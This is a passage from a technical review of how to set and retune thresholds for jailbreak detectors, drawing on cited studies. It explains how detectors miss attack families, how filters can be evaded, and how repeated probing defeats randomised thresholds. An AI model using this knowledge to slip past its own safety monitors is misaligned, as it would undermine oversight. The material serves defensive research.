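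In the earlier programme, Sharma and colleagues found that one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm. The classifier's scores and thresholds were not at fault, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

Independent results would help show how robust the production version is. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of the system, but do not report what those teams found. Kramár and colleagues also include no outside evaluation of the Gemini probes.

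## Which ways of tuning depend less on the known attacks?

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set most of their thresholds from benign conversations, so their collected attacks could not influence those thresholds. A defender can also tune for the worst attack family instead of the average, run several detectors or smoothing constants together, vary the threshold at random, or retune as attacks change. All of these options have drawbacks, usually more false alarms or lower detection of familiar attacks.

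### Thresholds from benign traffic alone

The quantile rule sets the threshold so that a share α of a benign sample scores above it. For the FPR to stay near α on later traffic, the benign scores must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the sample scores and the new score is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. A new benign score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n sample scores, and the conformal p-value turns that rank into a test:

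p = (1 + number of sample scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

A detector that raises an alarm whenever p is at most α has a false positive rate of at most α on average, whatever the distribution of the scores. The formula doesn't use any attacks, so it doesn't guarantee any detection rate.

"On average" here means across many sets of benign prompts, but the defender has only one. If k of the scores in that set lie above the threshold, the true FPR typically differs from α by about α/√k. With 200 prompts and a 5% target, k is 10 and the error is about 1.5 percentage points. Measuring the FPR on a finite test set adds more error, and Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance could plausibly produce a rate as high as about 9% from 200 prompts. Stricter targets need far more data. The rule can guarantee an FPR of 0.1% only with at least 999 benign prompts, and k reaches 10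 only with 10,000.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested what happens when exchangeability fails. They ran four detectors that use a language model's internal signals on four models and twelve jailbreak families, and set the first thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, the detector MTK had an FPR between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model, against a target of 5%. Most combinations of detector and model had an FPR above even the 9%. The small sample was not the main cause, because thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK lower FPRs.

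Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead lowered MTK's false positive rate on Llama-2 from 23.6% to 5.4%. But its average detection rate across the attack families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%, so the earlier threshold had achieved much of its detection by allowing too many false alarms. With a target false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors had an average detection rate above 41.6% on any model.

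MTK caught only 11.4% of attacks from the SAA family on Llama-2, despite a high AUROC. These attacks combine a fixed template with an optimised string of characters. Their scores lie so close together that raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught them all. A threshold set on 200 benign prompts can easily produce an FPR that far from its target, so chance variation in the benign sample could determine whether the detector catches the whole family or hardly any of it.

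Real traffic has its own drawback as calibration data, because it contains attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 WildChat prompts intended as benign examples. Even if a perfect scorer gave those 54 the highest scores, a threshold set to flag 0.1% of the sample would catch only 20 of them and miss the other 34. Defenders therefore need to clean the sample more carefully when they aim to flag a smaller share of it.

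The FPR is also an average over all benign traffic, and the rate may be much higher for some users. Biswas set ProtectAI-v2's threshold for an FPR of 1% on ordinary prompts, and the detector then flagged 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of injections. For the two Prompt-Guard detectors, the figures were 19% and 13%. People who work in security would often write such prompts.

In some systems, designers can calculate a detector's threshold from physical laws before anyone has collected attacks. Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, simulated drones that gather data from ground sensors, with a language model choosing which sensors to visit. An attacker alters the sensor reports. One check uses the positions of the drone and sensor to predict how much the radio signal should weaken,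 then compares the prediction with the report. Homaei and colleagues calculated in advance, from the receiver's measurement noise, that the check would react to an exaggeration of about 2.5%, and the simulated results matched. With twice the noise, the check would react only once the exaggeration reached about 5%.

Even a detector this accurate made the system perform worse. After each alarm, the system replaced the suspect report with the last one it had accepted. This kept the attacker from controlling the schedule, but it increased cumulative data packet loss by 79% with one detector and 74% with another, compared with no defence. Text also has no equivalent of the law that relates distance to signal strength.

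### Do other attacks help to set a threshold?

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a threshold tuned on a wide variety of attacks also works against an unknown one, using monitors for image classifiers. Such a monitor scores each prediction and rejects those likely to be wrong, so a wrong prediction stands in for an attack.

Dang and colleagues built 24 monitors from three image datasets, two networks and four scoring methods. They considered nine threats that could cause errors: three sets of images from unfamiliar categories, three distortions such as blur, and three adversarial attacks. With each threat in turn as the target, they chose the threshold using ordinary images alone or combined with the target threat, the eight other threats, or all nine threats. They changed only the threshold, not the scoring methods.

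To choose a threshold, they maximised either F1, after balancing the classes, or the geometric mean

g-mean = √(TPR·(1 − FPR))

Thresholds tuned with the target threat included did best. For a defender who doesn't know the target threat, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary images alone, for the g-mean. Compared with tuning for F1 on ordinary images plus the eight other threats, this gave a significantly better g-mean and no significant difference in F1. The 216 test cases share monitors and images, so the significance tests overstate the evidence.

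They illustrate the problem with a simple adversarial attack on small photographs, an example they picked because the thresholds differed widely. Each of the three thresholds below maximises the g-mean on the images used to tune it.

| Images used to set the threshold | Detection rate | FPR | g-mean on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 31.9% | 0.787 |
| Ordinary and target threat | 87.9% | 28.7% | 0.791 |
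| Ordinary and eight other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% | 0.719 |

The other threats included many altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly but the monitor scored as suspicious. Avoiding false alarms on these images required a higher threshold, and detection of the target fell by almost 30 points.

This is only indirect evidence about attack detectors. The ordinary images included some that the classifier got wrong, so even the first threshold depended on examples of what the monitor had to catch. A rule that accepts 95% of correct predictions is closer to the benign-only quantile, and it scored worse on both F1 and the g-mean. But the g-mean gives the FPR no more weight than the detection rate, and a service that receives few attacks could not tolerate an FPR of 32%.

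### Attacks can still shape the scores

A benign-only threshold removes the known attacks from one choice. The scorer may depend on them heavily, and MTK shows how. It stores 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts as references. For a new prompt, it sorts all of them by distance at each layer of the language model and calculates the average rank of the k nearest benign references:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)/k

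Here m_j is the number of malicious references closer to the prompt than the j-th nearest benign one. An outlier detection algorithm then flags prompts whose ranks across the layers are unusual for benign text.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary harmful prompts. After each change, they reset the threshold to give an FPR of 5%. Each cell gives the percentage of SAA attacks detected, then the average percentage for the other eleven families.

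| References | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 / 61.0 | 0.2 / 78.5 | 43.8 / 47.2 | 1.1 / 56.3 |
| Control | 0.0 / 55.5 | 0.2 / 78.9 | 35.7 / 41.7 | 0.9 / 55.9 |
| SAA-shaped | 70.6 / 56.4 | 100 / 72.7 | 32.4 / 9.5 | 100 / 49.2 |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references raised detection of SAA from almost nothing to 100% but lowered detection of the other families by about six or seven points. On Mistral, they lowered detection of SAA and nearly eliminated detection of the other families. The small loss on Llama-2's other families probably has nothing to do with SAA, because the control caused a similar loss. A defender who adds examples of the latest attack therefore has to test all the old families again.

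The results also depend on chance. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the references for Mistral and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. They also repeated the whole evaluation with about 50 random seeds. The seed in MTK's released code ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. They don't speculate about why, but results from that seed alone would overstate how well a typical copy of the detector performs.

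### Tuning for the worst family

Suppose two settings have the same FPR and these detection rates:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | 95% | 94% | 30% | 73% | 30% |
| Second setting | 75% | 72% | 66% | 71% | 66% |

The first setting has a higher average detection rate across the three families, but the second has a higher minimum. The overall detection rate is an average of the three rates, weighted by how often attackers use each family, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. The second setting therefore catches at least 66% of attacks for any mix of the three families, though it catches 20 percentage points fewer attacks from family 1 and 22 fewer from family 2. If attackers use those two families equally often, the first setting catches more attacks overall unless family 3 makes up more than 37% of them. But an attacker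 who knows about family 3 can use it exclusively, in which case the second setting catches more.

This guarantee does not cover a fourth family, which could easily be harder to detect than the worst known one. Fomin's results are not encouraging, because related remedies for training the scorer, such as giving small datasets more weight, barely changed accuracy on unseen datasets.

Detection rates measured on small families can also be misleading. Suppose a setting has a true detection rate of 80% on each of ten families, and the defender has 50 attacks from each. The lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 71% on average, just by chance. If the defender picks the setting with the highest minimum, the choice therefore depends partly on luck. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the smallest family had 19 prompts, so catching one more or one fewer would change its rate by about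 five points.

A family that no setting can catch causes a different problem. If every setting misses nearly all of it, the minimum is close to zero throughout and cannot guide the choice. The defender can instead calculate the regret for each family f and setting s:

regret = best TPR of any setting on f − TPR of s on f

The defender then picks the setting with the smallest worst-case regret. An attack family that every setting detects poorly has near-zero regret at all of them, so it no longer influences the choice.

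### Several smoothing constants at once

A detector can compute the moving averages for both a = 0.1 and a = 0.5 and raise an alarm when either passes its threshold. The chance of a false alarm at any token is at most the sum of the two separate chances. Raising both thresholds to about 3.2 standard deviations keeps that chance no higher than it would be for one average with a threshold at three.

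The table applies this to the long weak attack and the short strong attack from the worked example. It shows the chance that a smoothed score is above its threshold on the attack's last token.

| Smoothing constants | Long weak attack | Short strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 82% |
| 0.18 | 55% | 55% |
| 0.1 and 0.5 together | at least 73% | at least 76% |

Running both does six or seven points worse than the better single constant for each attack, but about 20 points better than the compromise of 0.18. The extra computation is negligible.

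More constants would cover more attack lengths but raise the thresholds further. With ten constants, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 3.64 standard deviations, and the guaranteed chances of detecting these two attacks fall to 57% and 60%. That calculation is too pessimistic, because averages with similar constants tend to produce false alarms on the same tokens. The defender can instead set the threshold from benign traffic by dividing every moving average by its standard deviation on benign text, taking each input's largest value across all averages and tokens, and applying the quantile rule to these maxima. This threshold accounts for the overlap in false alarms without using any attacks. The choice of constants still reflects a guess about how long attacks last, but assuming a range of lengths is a weaker assumption than assuming a single length.

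### Combining different detectors

Detectors that rely on different signs can catch attacks that others miss. With a 1% target on Llama-2, MTK caught none of the SAA attacks that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, while a filter for improbable text caught all of them. The two had FPRs of 1.4% and 0.6%, so a system that flags a prompt when either one does would flag at most 2.0% of benign prompts. But the filter caught only 17.1% of attacks on average across the families, and Zhan and colleagues showed that attackers can learn to evade such filters almost completely.

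The simple "either" rule treats all detectors alike. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, derived another rule for a defender who has several finished detectors and no data at all. Each detector k gives a probability q_k that an input is an attack, and each is good at detecting at least one of the attacker's methods. The combined probability q should be as close as possible to whichever detector disagrees with it most:

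choose q to minimise the largest D(q_k, q) over all k

D(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the probability q describes an event whose true probability is p. The solution is a weighted average of the detectors' outputs, with weights that are recalculated for each input. With only two outcomes, attack or benign, the largest disagreement always involves the highest or the lowest q_k, so the detectors in between have no influence. If one detector gives 0.9 and three give 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.3 but the minimax answer is 0.5. A single detector can therefore raise the score, whether it is a specialist that has recognised an attack or is giving a false alarm.

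Granese and colleagues combined four small networks that detect adversarial images and compared them with a single stronger detector, NSS. The attacker used different methods to produce several altered versions of each image, and a detection counted only if the defence caught every version. In the most favourable case, with 13 simultaneous attacks, the combination's AUROC was 79.5 points higher than NSS's. The combination did slightly worse than NSS against small alterations of the kind NSS had trained on.

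The rule sets the weights without using attacks, but the defender still needs a threshold for q. Granese and colleagues reported AUROC and the FPR at a detection rate of 95%, neither of which tests a threshold fixed in advance. All four networks had also trained on attacks from the same search method, and these attacks differed only in the quantity the search maximised. Granese and colleagues offer a bound for an attack that none of the networks can detect, similar to the bound by Ben-David and colleagues. They argue that evading several detectors at once would take a lot of resources, but they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

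### Varying the threshold at random

If the detector uses a new random threshold for each input, an attack that got through once will sometimes fail when the attacker repeats it.

Suppose a bold attack that scores just under 0.6 is worth 1 to the attacker, and a more cautious version that scores just under 0.4 is worth 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 has an FPR of 1%, and a threshold of 0.4 has one of 3%. Against a fixed threshold of 0.4, the attacker has to use the cautious version and gains 0.5. If the detector instead uses each threshold half the time, the bold attack succeeds half the time, for an average gain of 0.5, and the cautious one always succeeds and also gains 0.5. The attacker does no better than against the fixed threshold of 0.4, but the FPR falls from 3% to 2%.

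*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. The defender must randomise, but only among a small set of rules, each of which applies a threshold to the attacker's benefit. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also arrives at a random choice among threshold classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better against the worst-case attack in its model. But the defender in the example had to know what each attack was worth to the attacker to find the right probabilities. That is also an assumption about attacks, and it may be harder to check than a detection rate.

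In an early experiment, *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) compares one spam filter with random alternation between two others. Alternation raised accuracy from 66.1% to 86.8% on e-mail that included spam altered to evade detection, but lowered it from 98.4% to 96.2% on ordinary e-mail. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), which also covers malware in PDF files, attributes this kind of benefit to the attacker's uncertainty about which rule is in use.

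An attacker can remove much of that uncertainty by repeating attempts. In the example, an attacker who can submit the bolder attack five times has a 97% chance of at least one success. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submits each probe several times, discards those that get inconsistent answers and builds its attacks from the rest. The paper concludes that randomisation is ineffective against this kind of probing. Randomisation may still help where each failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, such as a suspended account.

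Using several smoothing constants at once usually works better than choosing one at random. Switching at random between 0.1 and 0.5 would give a 45% chance of detecting the long attacks and a 56% chance of detecting the short ones. Using both would raise those chances to at least 73% and 76%, with no more false alarms.

### Retuning as attacks change

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They combined 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month of data. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

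Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own decisions, without new human labels. At an FPR of 0.1%, the miss rate over the whole period fell from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as with correct labels for every prompt. This improvement came from retraining the scorer. Because they compared detectors at equal FPRs, the results do not show whether a threshold set one week would have kept the FPR at 0.1% the next week.

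The method depends on an accurate first detector and on attacks that change slowly. When the first detector had only a week of labelled data, weekly retraining on its own labels gave a detection rate of 97.3% at an FPR of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% when retraining used correct labels. With monthly retraining, the rate fell to 95.6%. The data probably also made the task easier. Piet and colleagues simulated many of the attacks by drawing jailbreaks from a public website each day in proportion to users' votes, so popular ones could recur from week to week. They also assumed that attackers don't try to evade the detector.

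If the detector labels a wholly new kind of attack as benign, the next version learns the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second monitor that tests what a prompt does. When a reply looks harmful, a language model separates the request from the suspected jailbreak around it. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful requests into the same jailbreak, sends them to a model and counts the kinds of harm in the replies. It raises an alarm if there are five or more.

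This monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But the monitor caught some attacks that the retrained detector missed, which used optimised strings of characters. It doesn't need examples of the attack for training, though it can find only jailbreaks that succeed and work with many different requests.

A defender also has to know when to retune. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, propose a test for whether a stream of attacks still comes from known methods. It calculates a conformal p-value for each prompt against each known method, this time using attacks as the calibration sample. A low p-value means the prompt is unusual for that method. For each method, the test averages −ln p over the last ten prompts. It then takes the smallest average, which belongs to the method that fits best. If that average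 stays above a threshold for three consecutive prompts, the test signals a new method.

Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn and set the threshold using only the known ones. Their test detected 45.8% of the switches to an unseen method. A competing test that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%, but only 37.7% when restricted to the last ten prompts. Both tests raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of streams that switched between known methods. Choosing between a short window and a long memory is the same problem as choosing how much to smooth. Unseen methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

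These streams contained only attacks. In real traffic, the defender would first have to separate the attacks, including those the current detector misses, from the benign prompts. Qian and colleagues added the two tests to existing jailbreak detectors and, after a signal, sent every subsequent prompt for stricter review. The share of successful attacks blocked rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Between 8% and 16% of the prompts in streams with a new method needed the extra review.

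Adding examples of a new family to a large tuning set may not help much. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, when the tuning set already contained the eight other threats, thresholds performed about equally well with and without the target threat. Tuning for the family the detector handles worst keeps the new examples from being diluted, because a new family counts as one family however few examples it has.

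Every round of retuning also needs a new test that is kept separate from the tuning. *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, fitted a detector's settings on 2,000 examples and those of a second, reviewing model on 1,000 others. It froze every threshold before running the final test on 41,981 attacks and 5,630 benign inputs. A defender who retunes every month needs a new test set and a new red team each time.
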